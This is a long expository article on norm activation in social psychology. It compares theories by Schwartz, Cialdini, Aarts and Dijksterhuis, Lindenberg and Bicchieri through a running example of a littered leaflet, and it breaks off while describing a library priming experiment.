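# Norm activation: why norms guide behaviour when they are on the agent's mind

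## What it means for a norm to be active

Norm activation is the process by which a norm that someone already knows becomes able to influence what they do now. Social psychologists developed the idea from the 1960s onwards to explain why people break many rules of conduct that they still agree with.

Littering became the standard case. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, chose it because the act is easy to observe and the norm against it is widely held. People litter anyway. In the spring of 2008 Schultz, Bator and colleagues, in *Littering in Context*, had pairs of observers watch 9,757 people at 130 outdoor sites in ten American states. In the general sample, 17% of disposals ended as litter. For smokers getting rid of cigarette butts, the figure was 65%. Yet Schultz and colleagues note that people agree almost unanimously that litter is unsightly.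 This is weaker than agreeing that it is wrong to litter, but few people defend littering. People also don't hide it much. Keep America Beautiful (2010) reported that half of Americans surveyed in 1969 admitted to littering, and that 15% of those surveyed in 2009 admitted to doing so in the past month.

Clearing up after others is even rarer. Budowle's *Behavioral Antecedent Interventions* describes a 1972 experiment in which the psychologist Leonard Bickman left two empty soda cans near a bin outside a college library. Eight of the 506 people who passed picked anything up.

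### The dispute over whether norms explain anything

Some psychologists concluded that norms explained behaviour poorly. The best known were John Darley and Bibb Latané, who had studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. According to Cialdini and colleagues' summary, they and others argued in 1970 that the concept of a norm was vague, too general, often contradictory and hard to test.

The serious charge is that norms contradict each other. Most people accept a norm of helping strangers in distress and also a norm of minding their own business, so one norm can explain why a bystander helps and the other why he walks on. A theory that can explain either outcome afterwards doesn't predict which will happen. Even so, Darley and Latané had left some room for norms in their earlier work on emergencies, where they set "obvious humanitarian norms" about helping a victim against the witness's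 fears about stepping in.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz answered the critics by studying helping, as they had. In *Normative explanations of helping behavior* (1973), he proposed that a person's own norms affect behaviour only under conditions that activate them. He tested one such condition, the person's tendency to accept or deny responsibility, using a mailed questionnaire that measured this tendency and people's norms about donating bone marrow to a stranger. *Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency* (1970) had already given some support to this idea. It repeated Darley and Latané's best-known experiment, in which participants overhear someone having a seizure, and found that people who tended to accept responsibility helped faster and more directly. *Normative influences on altruism* (1977) reported that norms and behaviour went together mainly in people whose personality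 favoured activation, and were not linked in people with the opposite disposition. This evidence is suggestive, but people who readily accept responsibility may well differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with norms.

Cialdini and colleagues argued more generally that norms "should motivate behavior primarily when they are activated". Someone can know the rule against littering, endorse it if asked, and still drop a flyer in a car park because the rule is not on their mind at that moment. On this view both camps had been right, because norms have a considerable effect on behaviour, but researchers who ignored which norm people were attending to would keep failing to find it.

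If researchers can explain every broken norm by saying it was inactive, this reply leaves the theory no easier to test than the one Darley and Latané complained about. The theory is testable only if researchers can define "active", and either activate a norm or measure its activation, without looking at whether people obeyed it.

### Kinds of norm

A norm is a shared expectation that people should, or should not, do a certain type of thing in a given context. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give two conditions in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*: enough people in the community follow the instruction, and they demand that they all follow it. In their coffee shop example, getting in line to order is a norm, while taking milk is just a common preference because plenty of people do it but nobody demands it of anyone else.

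The *injunctive norm* is what most others approve or disapprove of. In the queue, the other customers would disapprove of someone pushing in. The *descriptive norm* is what most others do, which in most coffee shops is to line up. People confuse the two norms because they usually agree. But at a packed festival stall, most people may push in even though everyone thinks it is rude. Cialdini and colleagues insist on the distinction because the two norms work on different motives. People follow descriptive norms because what others do is evidence of what is sensible and copying it saves thought, and they follow injunctive norms because approval and disapproval have consequences.

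A *personal norm* is a standard someone holds for their own conduct, whatever others expect. A customer acts on one when she goes to the back of the line even though a friend near the front is waving her in and nobody behind would mind. A *situational norm* is a norm tied to a kind of place or occasion. For example, customers queue at the counter but help themselves to milk and sugar at the table without queueing. Situational norms seem very specific. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene.

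These labels overlap. The coffee queue is situational, injunctive and descriptive at once, and for many people personal too. Authors also use the labels somewhat differently. Cialdini and colleagues apply "descriptive norm" to behaviour as morally neutral as choosing a consumer product, so taking milk in coffee would count as one, whereas for Malle and colleagues it is not a norm.

### From memory to use

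The term "activation" comes from the psychology of memory and is easily confused with related terms. The standard account is a 1996 review by the psychologist E. Tory Higgins, and *Motivation in Mental Accessibility* (Eitam and Higgins, 2010) restates its definitions.

*Availability* means only that an idea is stored in memory, even if it is nowhere near coming to mind. Practically every adult has the queueing norm available. *Accessibility* is how little outside stimulation it takes to move the idea from a latent state to an active one. Recent use raises accessibility for a while, and frequent use can raise it permanently. Someone who has spent the morning queueing in a passport office will need very little prompting to think of queues.

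*Applicability* is how well the idea fits the case, which Higgins treats as the overlap between the features of the idea and the features of the thing in front of the person. If two people near a counter are just talking, not waiting in line, the queueing norm doesn't apply to them, however accessible it is. Low applicability probably accounts for some ordinary littering. In polling reported by Keep Scotland Beautiful's *You're not a litterer forever*, a quarter of people admitted to dropping things like fruit peel and sandwich crusts "because it will biodegrade". Many of them presumably know the rule against littering but don't count an apple core as litter, so a reminder not to litter wouldn't do much to stop them.

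*Salience* is the power to attract attention. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Salience and Cognitive Accessibility* (2015) illustrates it with an experiment in which people looked at pictures of a bank customer pulling out either a pistol or a chequebook. Eye tracking showed that they were more likely to look at the pistol. Here an object is salient, but writers on norms also call a norm salient when a person's attention is on the norm itself. "Norm focus" is another name for this. A conspicuous object can direct attention to a norm, but one with no link to any norm will not produce norm focus.

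Experimenters can vary these things separately. In Higgins and Brendl's *Accessibility and Applicability* (1995), participants read about someone's behaviour and gave their impressions of it. They differed in how readily the idea "conceited" usually came to mind. Some had recently met the idea in another context, with a short or long delay before the reading, and others had not. The behaviours also varied in how well they fitted the word.

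Ideas can also activate one another. On the usual account, memory is a network of linked ideas, and activating one sends some activation along the links to its neighbours. This is *spreading activation*. For example, reading "doctor" briefly makes "nurse" easier to recognise. Cialdini and colleagues supposed that norms sit in such a network too. They had 95 students rate how normative 35 norms were, and 87 others rate how close each was to the norm against littering, on a scale from 1 (identical) to 9 (unrelated). From norms of roughly equal strength, they then picked three at different distances: recycling (3.57), turning off the lights when last to leave a room (5.74) and voting (7.12). If activation spreads, a reminder to recycle should bring the littering norm to mind more than a reminder to vote does. The ratings show only which norms students think are alike, so it is a further assumption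 that activation follows the same paths. Cialdini and colleagues also acknowledge that some psychologists explain such effects without spreading activation.

Eitam and Higgins later distinguished a latent idea from a *stimulated* one, which something in the surroundings has excited, and both from an *active* one, which can affect thought and action. They argue that a stimulated idea becomes active only if it is relevant to what the person wants, needs to know or is trying to manage. They cite experiments by Ruud Custers and Henk Aarts in which words about socialising changed how much effort people put in, but only among people who valued socialising. If Eitam and Higgins are right, presenting someone with a norm does not guarantee that it will become active.

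### How psychologists detect activation

Asking people is a bad way to find out whether a norm is active, because a question about a norm brings it to mind. Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003), in *The Silence of the Library*, object to questionnaire studies on this ground. They argue that people answering questions about norms and reasons are in a reflective mode, so the method will make normative behaviour look deliberate whether or not it is.

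Psychologists use *priming*, which means exposing someone to one stimulus to change how they respond to a later one. Eitam and Higgins describe the usual steps. First, the experimenter presents a meaningful stimulus, such as a word or picture, either openly or too briefly for participants to notice. The experimenter makes sure that participants take it in, often through a task that seems unrelated to the rest of the study, and gives no hint that it might be useful later. Finally, the experimenter tests whether the idea has affected what participants think, how they interpret something ambiguous, or what they do.

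One such test is the *lexical decision task*. A string of letters appears on a screen, and the participant decides as quickly as possible whether it is a word. The participant doesn't have to report on a norm, or even think about one. People recognise a word faster when the idea behind it is already partly active. Suppose people who have just seen a picture of a library recognise "quiet" faster than others do, but recognise unrelated words at the same speed. The idea of being quiet has then become more accessible to them.

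It is less clear that the task detects a *norm*. Libraries are quiet, so "library" might speed up responses to "quiet" the way "snow" does for "white", without any thought that people ought to be quiet there. Aarts and Dijksterhuis compared people who expected to visit the library with people who only studied its picture. This helps somewhat, because a mere association should show up in both groups.

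The other common test measures overt behaviour. Researchers prime people and then watch what they do, preferably without their knowing. Behaviour is what everyone cares about, but it is also where priming research has had the most trouble. Early studies looked at how primes changed people's impressions of others, and experimenters turned to behaviour in large numbers only from the late 1990s. Molden (2014), in *Understanding Priming Effects in Social Psychology*, lists several failures to replicate priming results, published in 2012 and 2013, and says that few people doubt priming in general. However, nobody had specified which effects to trust.

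### Accessible, aware, acted on

"The norm was active" can mean that the norm was accessible, that the person was aware of it, or that it changed what the person did. Writers conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

A norm can be accessible without affecting behaviour. Aarts and Dijksterhuis give the example of someone who passes the library on the way to the cafeteria. Seeing the library may make the idea of silence slightly more accessible, but the person has no reason to lower their voice because they aren't going in. Awareness of a norm doesn't guarantee compliance either, since people sometimes park in front of no-parking signs they have seen.

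Whether awareness is *necessary* is more contested. Aarts and Dijksterhuis argue that it isn't, and that a familiar setting can bring about the right behaviour without a conscious decision. They ask whether people who kept a clean mailroom clean in one of Cialdini's experiments were aware of the norm, and answer "Perhaps, perhaps not." The question is difficult partly because people can be aware of a prime but not of its influence on them. Molden points out that this is the case in most priming experiments, and that when people do notice the influence, the effect often disappears or even reverses. This doesn't carry straight over to norms, though. The purpose of a sign asking people not to litter is obvious, and the claim that attention to a norm promotes compliance doesn't depend on people being unaware of the norm or its influence.

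People can behave as a norm requires for reasons unrelated to it. Malle and colleagues say that someone complies with a norm only if they know it and follow it *because* others do so and demand it. A student who sits silently in a library because she has nobody to talk to is not complying with the norm of silence. The same problem affects field experiments. People litter less in clean places, but Cialdini and colleagues point out that this could be imitation, or a feeling that one more wrapper does less damage where there is already a mess. They designed their experiments to tell these explanations apart, but they could not stop people in a car park to ask what they were thinking. They acknowledge that they never measured attention to the norm directly, and they infer activation from behaviour. A lexical decision task has the opposite limitation. A quick response to "quiet" does not show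 whether anyone will lower their voice, so Aarts and Dijksterhuis ran a separate experiment on overt behaviour.

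## Theories of how an active norm comes to guide behaviour

Researchers who agree that a norm has to be active before it affects behaviour disagree about what activates it and how it then guides behaviour. An example makes the five main accounts easier to compare. A woman entering a public park takes a leaflet she doesn't want from someone at the gate. There is no bin in sight, so she can drop the leaflet or carry it until she finds one. She knows and accepts the norm against littering.

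### Schwartz's norm activation model

In Schwartz's model, people help others because they feel morally obliged to act on their personal norms. Schwartz assumes that they anticipate a moral cost if they don't. They feel this obligation when they hold two beliefs. The first is *awareness of consequences*, which De Groot and Steg (2009), in *Morality and Prosocial Behavior*, define as knowing that failing to act will harm other people or things one values. The second is *ascription of responsibility*, which is feeling responsible for that harm.

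So the woman first has to realise that a dropped leaflet will spoil the path, or leave someone else to pick it up. Then she has to accept that she would be responsible. If she does, she feels obliged to hold on to the leaflet. But she can also talk herself out of that obligation by deciding that one leaflet makes no difference, or that the council should have provided a bin, and then drop it without feeling guilty.

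Harland, Staats and Wilke (2007), in *Situational and Personality Factors as Direct or Personal Norm Mediated Predictors*, point out that environmental researchers usually test only two of the situational activators in Schwartz's model, awareness of need and situational responsibility. The full model also includes two other situational activators, efficacy and ability, and two personality traits, awareness of consequences and denial of responsibility. For the woman, efficacy is roughly whether carrying the leaflet would do any good, and ability is whether she has a free hand.

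Researchers also disagree about how the parts fit together. Some treat awareness and responsibility as moderators, meaning that the personal norm already exists and these beliefs determine whether it has any effect. If so, among people who deny responsibility, those with strong norms should behave no better than those with weak ones. *Normative explanations of helping behavior* found this pattern. Three months after 132 women had filled in the questionnaire about bone marrow, they received an appeal for donors from an apparently unrelated source. Personal norms correlated with volunteering among women who readily accepted responsibility, but not among those who hardly felt responsible.

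Others treat the model as a chain, with the personal norm as a mediator. Awareness of the harm produces a feeling of responsibility, which produces the obligation, which produces the behaviour. If so, "activation" is a slightly misleading word, because these beliefs build up the obligation rather than just triggering an existing one. De Groot and Steg note that on the chain reading it makes sense for a campaign to start by raising awareness of the problem, while on the switch reading it may be enough to increase people's feeling of responsibility.

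De Groot and Steg compared the readings in five studies, which mostly supported the chain. In one, 112 people in Groningen answered questions about household energy use. Those who felt more responsible for energy problems felt more obliged to save energy (a standardised coefficient of 0.57), and those who felt more obliged found energy-saving policies more acceptable. When the analysis included both responsibility and obligation, obligation still predicted acceptance (0.44), but responsibility no longer clearly did (0.17). Neither awareness nor responsibility altered how strongly obligation and acceptance were related.

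This isn't conclusive, because the questionnaire itself would have activated people's norms, so the study can't show what happens when a norm is inactive. Schwartz's design, with a three-month gap and an unrelated appeal, was a much better test of activation. Some evidence also supports a mixture. In a study of 1,128 households that De Groot and Steg describe, awareness worked through the personal norm, while responsibility determined whether the norm led anyone to join an energy-saving programme.

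### Focus theory

Schwartz's theory requires the woman to think about harm, but Cialdini and his colleagues hold that she only has to notice something. In their theory, descriptive and injunctive norms can favour opposite actions, and she will follow the one she is attending to. Anything that directs her attention can be the trigger, such as a sign, a conspicuous piece of rubbish or another visitor.

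The theory makes a surprising prediction about what happens when the woman sees a man drop his leaflet. If the path is otherwise spotless, she should become less likely to drop hers, because his leaflet draws her attention to the fact that almost nobody litters there. If leaflets already cover the path, seeing him drop one should make her more likely to litter, because she notices that almost everybody does. A theory that people simply copy each other can't explain both effects. Drawing her attention to the injunctive norm should reduce littering on either path, since most people disapprove of littering even where others have done it.

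Lindenberg, Six and Keizer (2021), in *Social Contagion and Goal Framing*, object that when the two norms conflict, the theory predicts only that the more salient one will win. The theory also makes the same prediction whether the woman takes the litter as evidence of what is sensible or as a sign of contempt for the rule, and it does not require her to feel any obligation.

It is also hard to get people to focus on just one of the two kinds of norm. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, reviews evidence that people of all ages confuse what is common with what is right. For example, children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and said things like "that's not allowed". If adults do the same with litter, telling them that nobody drops it may also lead them to think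 that dropping it is wrong. The distinction still holds, since people can see others doing something and think it wrong. But an experimenter who means to activate only a descriptive norm may well activate both.

### A learned link between place and behaviour

Aarts and Dijksterhuis think that people can often follow a norm without paying attention to it. On their account, children first learn how to do certain things, such as lowering their voices or tidying up. Parents, teachers and the media then repeatedly tell them where they ought to do these things, which links the place with the behaviour in memory. Planning to go to the place then makes the behaviour more accessible, and people adjust what they are already doing without deciding to.

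The plan to visit is essential because, Aarts and Dijksterhuis argue, people don't need to respond to a building unless they are going in. Someone who meets a stranger, by contrast, has to respond somehow, so it is useful for ideas about the stranger to come to mind immediately. Aarts and Dijksterhuis describe the effect of places as automatic but dependent on a goal. The woman's intention to visit the park leads her to be tidy, although she never intended to be.

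Following a situational norm resembles a habit, but habits take practice, whereas people can learn a norm second-hand. Someone who has never been inside an expensive restaurant may know very well how to behave there. The norm's influence should therefore depend on how strongly a person links the place with the behaviour, not on how often she has been there. In the leaflet case, a woman who strongly links parks with tidiness will keep the leaflet without thinking about it. If she is only passing the gate to catch a bus, seeing the same park should have no effect.

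People with weak links would presumably need a conscious reminder. Aarts and Dijksterhuis suggest that this was true of Cialdini's participants, who littered least when a piece of watermelon lay on an otherwise clean floor, though they acknowledge they haven't tested this. It would make the two theories compatible, with well-learned norms guiding behaviour through automatic links and other norms guiding it through attention. But few norms get as much publicity as the one against littering, so if people need a reminder to follow even that one, the automatic route may not cover very many norms.

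### Goal-framing theory

In the three accounts so far, a particular norm becomes active. The sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg thinks they leave out the more important question of whether the person currently wants to follow norms at all.

Lindenberg and Steg (2007), in *Normative, Gain and Hedonic Goal Frames Guiding Environmental Behavior*, define an active goal as a motive and the knowledge that goes with it, especially knowledge of how to achieve the goal. People usually have several goals at once, but one tends to dominate. A *goal frame* is this dominant goal together with its effects on what people notice and remember, which options occur to them and how they judge those options.

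Three goals are broad enough to do this across most of life. The *hedonic* goal is to feel better right now. The *gain* goal is to protect and improve one's resources, such as money, time and status, over a longer period. The *normative* goal is to act appropriately.

The woman's situation looks different in each frame. In a hedonic frame the leaflet is a nuisance, and she notices how easy it would be to drop it. In a gain frame she wonders whether there is a fine for littering, or whether the leaflet has a voucher on it. In a normative frame she looks around for a bin and sees the people on the benches as possible judges. She might hold on to the leaflet in any of the three, but for different reasons. In a gain frame she follows the norm only as far as she expects rewards or penalties, so she'll keep the leaflet while the park warden is watching and perhaps not afterwards. Lindenberg and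 colleagues regard compliance as unstable when it depends on rewards and penalties, or on being pleasant.

In Lindenberg and Steg's account, a person in a normative frame first wants to act appropriately and then searches her memory or surroundings for what that would involve, since the frame doesn't contain a list of rules. The search is easy when she is deciding what to do with a leaflet, but much harder when she is about to move house and finds a bottle of white spirit by the door. Norms such as "protect the environment" require knowledge and some intelligent effort, so Lindenberg calls them *smart norms*. People who can't work out what to do tend to give up, and a hedonic or gain goal takes over. On this view, a good deal of bad behaviour comes from people who were willing to behave well but didn't know how, and moral exhortation won't help them.

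#### Goals in the background

The other two goals still strengthen the dominant goal if they point the same way and weaken it if they don't. When the normative goal is dominant, for example, a hedonic goal supports it if the person gets a warm glow from helping, and a gain goal works against it if helping is expensive.

Lindenberg and Steg illustrate the conflict with a person in a normative frame who is choosing outdoor paint, when the paint that is best for the environment costs the most. She still ranks the paints by how appropriate they are, but the price may lead her to choose one further down the ranking. In a gain frame she would rank the paints by price, and concern for the environment would shift her choice a little. Similarly, a tired woman with a leaflet might rank carrying it first, tucking it behind a bench second and dropping it last, and settle for the bench.

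Lindenberg and Steg think that whether mentioning money puts people in a gain frame depends on what the money signifies. Money often displaces people's own reasons for doing something, but Lindenberg and Steg cite evidence that rewards can increase people's own motivation when people don't see them as an attempt at control.

#### Why the normative frame needs support

Lindenberg holds that the hedonic goal starts out as the strongest of the three, because it serves basic needs such as hunger. The gain goal serves those needs indirectly, and Lindenberg and Steg, following Max Weber, think it requires institutions such as secure property rights before people will act for their future selves. The normative goal serves the needs of the group and requires the most outside support, from institutions, moral talk, and other people's disapproval when someone breaks a norm.

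*Norm-following behavior and its sensitivity to cues* (Lindenberg, 2011) gives an evolutionary argument for this order. Groups exist because individuals benefit from belonging to them, so selfish motives will generally come first. But a group whose members never put their own interests aside would produce nothing worth sharing. Groups therefore need ways to reverse the order temporarily.

This story plausibly explains why concern for norms would need prompting. It gives weaker support to the claim Lindenberg and colleagues rely on most, that the normative goal decays unless something keeps renewing it, even in people who think of themselves as moral. It is equally plausible that early humans depended so heavily on their groups that fear of breaking the rules became as basic as hunger, and evolutionary considerations won't decide between the two accounts. Lindenberg and Steg do cite a study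 in which people were more likely to act for the environment when they enjoyed it than when they were following norms, particularly if the behaviour was difficult. That result fits the ranking but provides little evidence that the normative goal decays.

#### Other people's respect for norms

If the normative goal needs constant support, other people's behaviour matters a great deal. On focus theory, the woman infers from the litter that people commonly drop things here. Lindenberg and colleagues think she infers that other visitors put their own comfort ahead of a norm they knew about. This weakens her goal to act appropriately and so makes her more likely to break other norms, including ones unrelated to litter, an effect called cross-norm inhibition. The reverse should also happen, with people keeping other norms after seeing someone take trouble over one. One person can be enough, because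 the effect depends on respect for the norm and not on how many people show it.

It also matters who the other people are. Disrespect from people like herself should weaken the woman's normative goal. Litter from a group she wouldn't want to be associated with should strengthen it, because it reminds her what her own group stands for. Lindenberg and colleagues describe an experiment at Berlin's main station in which passers-by were less likely to smoke illegally after passing punks who were doing so. This refinement is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. A researcher who finds that litter had no effect could always say that people attributed it to outsiders, unless he had checked beforehand.

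These processes apply to official rules only if people regard the rules as norms. Lindenberg and colleagues imagine a hotel that requires staff to use a ladder, not a chair, when they fix a loose curtain. Employees will feel obliged to do so if management is legitimate and follows its own rules, if other employees fetch the ladder when nobody is checking, and if the rule makes sense to them, for instance because people have fallen off chairs. Otherwise they will follow it only when a supervisor is around or the ladder is close by.

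Finally, people who already want to follow norms look to others for the details. A new employee who means to be on time still has to learn from colleagues whether arriving five minutes late is acceptable. This resembles imitation, but it should happen only in people whose normative goal is already dominant. A tourist who picks the crowded restaurant over the empty one is also following others, but to find a good meal.

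### Measuring goal frames

Goal-framing theory can explain nearly anything if researchers work out the frame from the behaviour, as Lindenberg and Steg do in their own review. One study found that a theory based on costs and benefits predicted people's choice of transport far better than Schwartz's model did, and Lindenberg and Steg infer that people are in a gain frame when the stakes are high. Another found that feelings about driving predicted commuting by car better than costs did, and they suggest that a hedonic frame may be at work. Both interpretations may be right, but neither study identified the frame in advance.

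Onwezen (2022), in *Goal-framing theory for sustainable food behaviour*, tried to measure frames directly. She observes that researchers often invoke the theory without testing which goal is active, or treat frames as fixed traits. In her first survey, 1,100 Dutch adults rated how important various goals were when they chose food. Their answers fell into four groups rather than the theory's three, with a *moral* frame, about living up to one's own ideals, separate from the normative one.

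Whether this corrects Lindenberg depends heavily on the questions Onwezen asked. Her normative questions were about fitting in with the values of friends and family, winning approval and "showing others that one is doing what is right". Lindenberg and Steg would probably assign some of that to the gain frame, since status is a resource, and their normative frame includes what people themselves think they ought to do. So her result shows that people distinguish between their principles and their reputation, but it doesn't show that acting appropriately is two goals.

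Her second survey asked people to imagine one of three situations: shopping at a supermarket, ordering a treat online, or stopping at a petrol station because they were hungry. The situation had little effect on people's frames, accounting for about 0.6% of the variation in hedonic and normative scores and making no significant difference to gain scores. People rated hedonic and gain goals highest in all three situations. Lindenberg would expect this order, though people may also be reluctant to admit that they choose food for prestige. The moral frame was most strongly associated with intending to eat less meat.

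In a third study, Onwezen tried to put 1,651 people into particular frames by asking them to imagine shopping with a certain aim. The instructions had some effect on the aims people later reported, although people in the other conditions often reported hedonic and gain aims too. When asked what they would cook, 20% of people in the moral condition named a vegetarian dish, against 16% in the normative condition, 13% in the gain condition and 12% in the hedonic condition. The 20% figure is surprisingly low, because the moral instructions had told people to make a dish "that considers the environment and animal welfare".

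These questionnaires concerned imagined shopping, and respondents rated how important a goal was to them, which seems closer to a lasting value than a passing frame. That could explain why the situation made so little difference. But goal-framing theory depends on frames that shift from moment to moment, and the questionnaires detected only small shifts.

### Bicchieri's scripts and expectations

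The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri relies instead on what people expect of each other, which is easier to ask about. Her account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) draws on game theory and research on memory. On this account, a person first categorises the situation by comparing it with others she remembers. The category calls up a *script*, a stored outline of who does what, and in what order, in situations of that kind. A restaurant script, for example, has customers sitting down, ordering, eating and paying. The script also includes norms and beliefs about how other people will behave.

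Whether a person complies with an active norm depends on what they believe about other people. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know about and conditionally prefer to follow. The condition is that they believe enough others follow it and enough others think they ought to follow it (and may be prepared to punish them if they don't). A norm can therefore exist in a community where nobody obeys it, because each person would follow it only if they believed that enough others did.

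Bicchieri also puts this mathematically. A person's utility is her material payoff minus a penalty for breaching the norm. The penalty is *k* times *L*, where *k* is how much she cares about the norm and *L* is the largest loss that a breach inflicts on anyone else. If dropping the leaflet saves the woman trouble worth *c*, she will drop it when *c* is greater than *kL*. This model describes someone deliberating, but Bicchieri thinks that people more often follow the script quickly, without weighing gains against losses.

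Because of its categorising step, this account predicts more directly than the others that people in the same situation will act differently if they categorise it differently. The woman may see herself as a visitor to a public park, and the script for that includes looking after the place. Or she may see herself as someone whom an advertiser has just pestered, in which case the leaflet is his rubbish and the norm against littering barely comes to mind. If changing how people categorise such an encounter made no difference to what they did, that would be evidence against this part of the account.

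Bicchieri's theory also predicts that the woman will drop the leaflet if she believes that everyone disapproves of littering but that everyone does it. Some people would carry it anyway. Bicchieri would say that they are following a personal norm, which doesn't depend on what others do. This explanation is reasonable if researchers establish who has conditional preferences before they observe what people do, but otherwise it could be used to dismiss any counterexample.

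### Where the predictions part

The woman may carry her leaflet to a bin under all five accounts, so watching her do it gives us little evidence about which is right. The table shows how littering should change under each account when one feature of the scene changes.

| Account | She is passing the park, not going in | Someone adds a "no graffiti" sign to a wall with graffiti on it | Leaflets cover the path, and she knows that a group she despises dropped them |
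|---|---|---|---|
| Norm activation model | No change | No change | Less, if the mess makes her think about the harm |
| Focus theory | No change | Less | More |
| Place–behaviour link | More | No change | No change |
| Goal-framing theory | No change | More | Less |
| Bicchieri's scripts | No change | Depends on what she infers about other visitors | No change, if the group is not one whose behaviour matters to her |

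Only some of these predictions come from the theorists. Aarts and Dijksterhuis are committed to the prediction about passing by, and Lindenberg and colleagues to those about the sign and the despised group. The others require some interpretation, especially for Schwartz's model, which barely covers signs.

Lindenberg and colleagues argue that, according to focus theory, a prohibition sign next to graffiti should strengthen the injunctive norm and so reduce littering. Their own theory predicts that the sign increases littering by making the disrespect more blatant, and a Dutch field experiment found that littering increased. But a defender of focus theory could reply that the sign draws attention to the graffiti, and so to how many people ignore the rules there, in which case focus theory would also predict more littering. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure what people were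 attending to.

Bicchieri's account could explain the same result by a change in beliefs. The woman might see the defaced wall, conclude that people who come here don't care about rules, and expect them to litter. Researchers could test this by asking people how many visitors they think drop litter. If the graffiti led people to litter without changing their answers, the result would favour Lindenberg's account.

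### Awareness

In Schwartz's theory, a person must be aware of the harm, and probably of their own norm, for the norm to guide behaviour. In Cialdini's, they must notice something in the situation but need not put it into words. Aarts and Dijksterhuis do not require the person to be aware of the norm. Bicchieri allows for both conscious deliberation and a quick, heuristic route. Goal-framing theory can probably accommodate either, though following smart norms clearly takes thought.

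Many recent theorists think a norm can guide behaviour without the agent's awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes researchers who are willing to posit mechanisms that look nothing like conscious deliberation. Heyes goes further and explains how compliance without awareness could develop. She argues that in early childhood, compliance depends entirely on general-purpose learning of a kind that rats and birds also have. Victorian children learned to stand up when an adult came into the room because adults rewarded it with smiles and attention. After enough repetition they stood up by reflex, and might have found it hard to stop. Explicit thought about what people ought to do develops gradually during childhood, largely through talking to others, and then modifies these habits.

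If Heyes is right, whether awareness is necessary depends on the behaviour, and probably also on the person's age. Explicit processes interfere with one another and implicit ones generally don't, so her view could be tested by asking people to hold a long number in their heads as they take the leaflet. If people hold on to the leaflet out of habit, remembering the number should make no difference. If they have to think about the harm, or work out what the norm requires, more of them should drop the leaflet.

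A reflex of this sort may not count as following a norm. Heyes prefers to define the subject by behaviour, as complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them, because nobody knows what a rule in the head would look like. But compliance has to be compliance with something, so it's difficult to keep rules out of the definition. On the stricter definition that Malle and colleagues use, the Victorian child who stands up by pure reflex isn't complying with a norm, since others' demands are no longer her reason for standing. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* proposes that norms depend on various processes, which differ between norms and between people. If so, there may be no single mechanism for the five accounts to explain, and several could be true of different cases. This is sensible, but such a theory has to specify which process operates when, or no result could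 count against it.

### One norm or a whole motive

Lindenberg and colleagues say they disagree with Cialdini about whether a particular norm becomes active or the goal of following norms in general does. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because Cialdini and colleagues also expected activation to spread from one norm to others.

The two theories predict different patterns. If activation spreads between related norms, a reminder about recycling should reduce littering more than one about voting, which is a more distant norm. If the reminder strengthens a general wish to act appropriately, closeness shouldn't matter much, and a reminder about voting should work about as well, provided that people take the duty to vote as seriously. A steep decline in the effect with distance would therefore favour Cialdini's theory, while little or no decline would favour Lindenberg's. An experiment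 that uses just one unrelated norm can't distinguish between them.

### Whether activation is enough

Someone might have the norm against littering in mind and not care about it. The original version of the place–behaviour account does not clearly allow for this, since it holds that planning to visit the park activates the behaviour directly. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) reports two experiments on this question, one that measured people's tendency to conform to social norms and one that used priming to activate it. In both, planning to visit a library made normative behaviour more accessible when the tendency to conform was active.

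These experiments suggest that the wish to conform affects whether a norm comes to mind in the first place, rather than whether people act on a norm that has already come to mind. This brings the account much closer to Lindenberg's, in which the wish to act appropriately comes first and the particular norm second. It also agrees with Eitam and Higgins's view that an idea becomes active only if it is relevant to what the person wants. However, the experiments measured accessibility, not behaviour, so they don't show whether people who don't care to conform would behave differently.

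The opposite view is that norms are motivating in themselves. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, whose 2006 model Heyes criticises, proposed an innate mechanism that stores norms and produces a desire to comply with them for their own sake. Heyes accepts that people sometimes comply with norms for their own sake, but thinks they can learn to do so. If people smile at a child often enough for standing up for adults, the act itself becomes rewarding, and the child does it even when no smile is likely. Whether the motivation is innate or learned, a separate wish to conform would be unnecessary, at least for norms that a person has practised for years. A woman who has carried her litter home since childhood may feel uncomfortable dropping a leaflet, whatever she thinks of conformity.

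## Laboratory experiments with libraries and restaurants

Planning to visit a place may bring its norms to mind and make people follow them without deciding to. This idea rests mainly on three experiments that Aarts and Dijksterhuis ran with Dutch undergraduates. Two used the norm of being quiet in a library, and the other used the norm of good manners in an exclusive restaurant.

They began with two surveys to check that students see silence in libraries and good manners in restaurants as normative. They showed 66 students a picture of a library and 62 others a picture of an exclusive restaurant. The students rated, among other things, how they behaved in such places, what people important to them thought they should do there, and what most people did. Students who thought that people important to them expected silence were more likely to say they kept quiet (a correlation of 0.37). The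 correlation for good manners was 0.46. In both surveys, these expectations were the only rating that still predicted how students said they behaved after controlling for the others, which included their own attitudes and how often they visited.

In the surveys, students had to reflect on a norm and then report their own behaviour, a weakness that Aarts and Dijksterhuis see in other people's questionnaires. The surveys also don't separate the injunctive norm from the descriptive one very well, because students who thought others expected good manners in restaurants usually thought most people had them too (0.73). Still, hardly anyone would deny that silence in a library is a norm.

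### Words about silence

The first experiment had 50 participants, who believed they were doing unrelated tasks for several research teams. Each looked for 30 seconds at a picture of either the inside of a library or an empty railway platform. The *library visitors* saw the library and expected to go there after the experiment. The *library viewers* saw the same picture but expected only to answer questions about it. The *station visitors* saw the platform and expected to go to the station. Nobody went anywhere, though some students asked when they would be leaving.

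They then did a lexical decision task with 24 strings of letters, half of them nonsense. Four of the real words were about silence (the Dutch for "silent", "quiet", "still" and "whisper"), and eight were neutral words such as "large" and "begin". The library visitors recognised the silence words in 524 milliseconds on average, against 568 for the library viewers and 578 for the station visitors. The groups hardly differed on the neutral words, at 553, 566 and 562 milliseconds.

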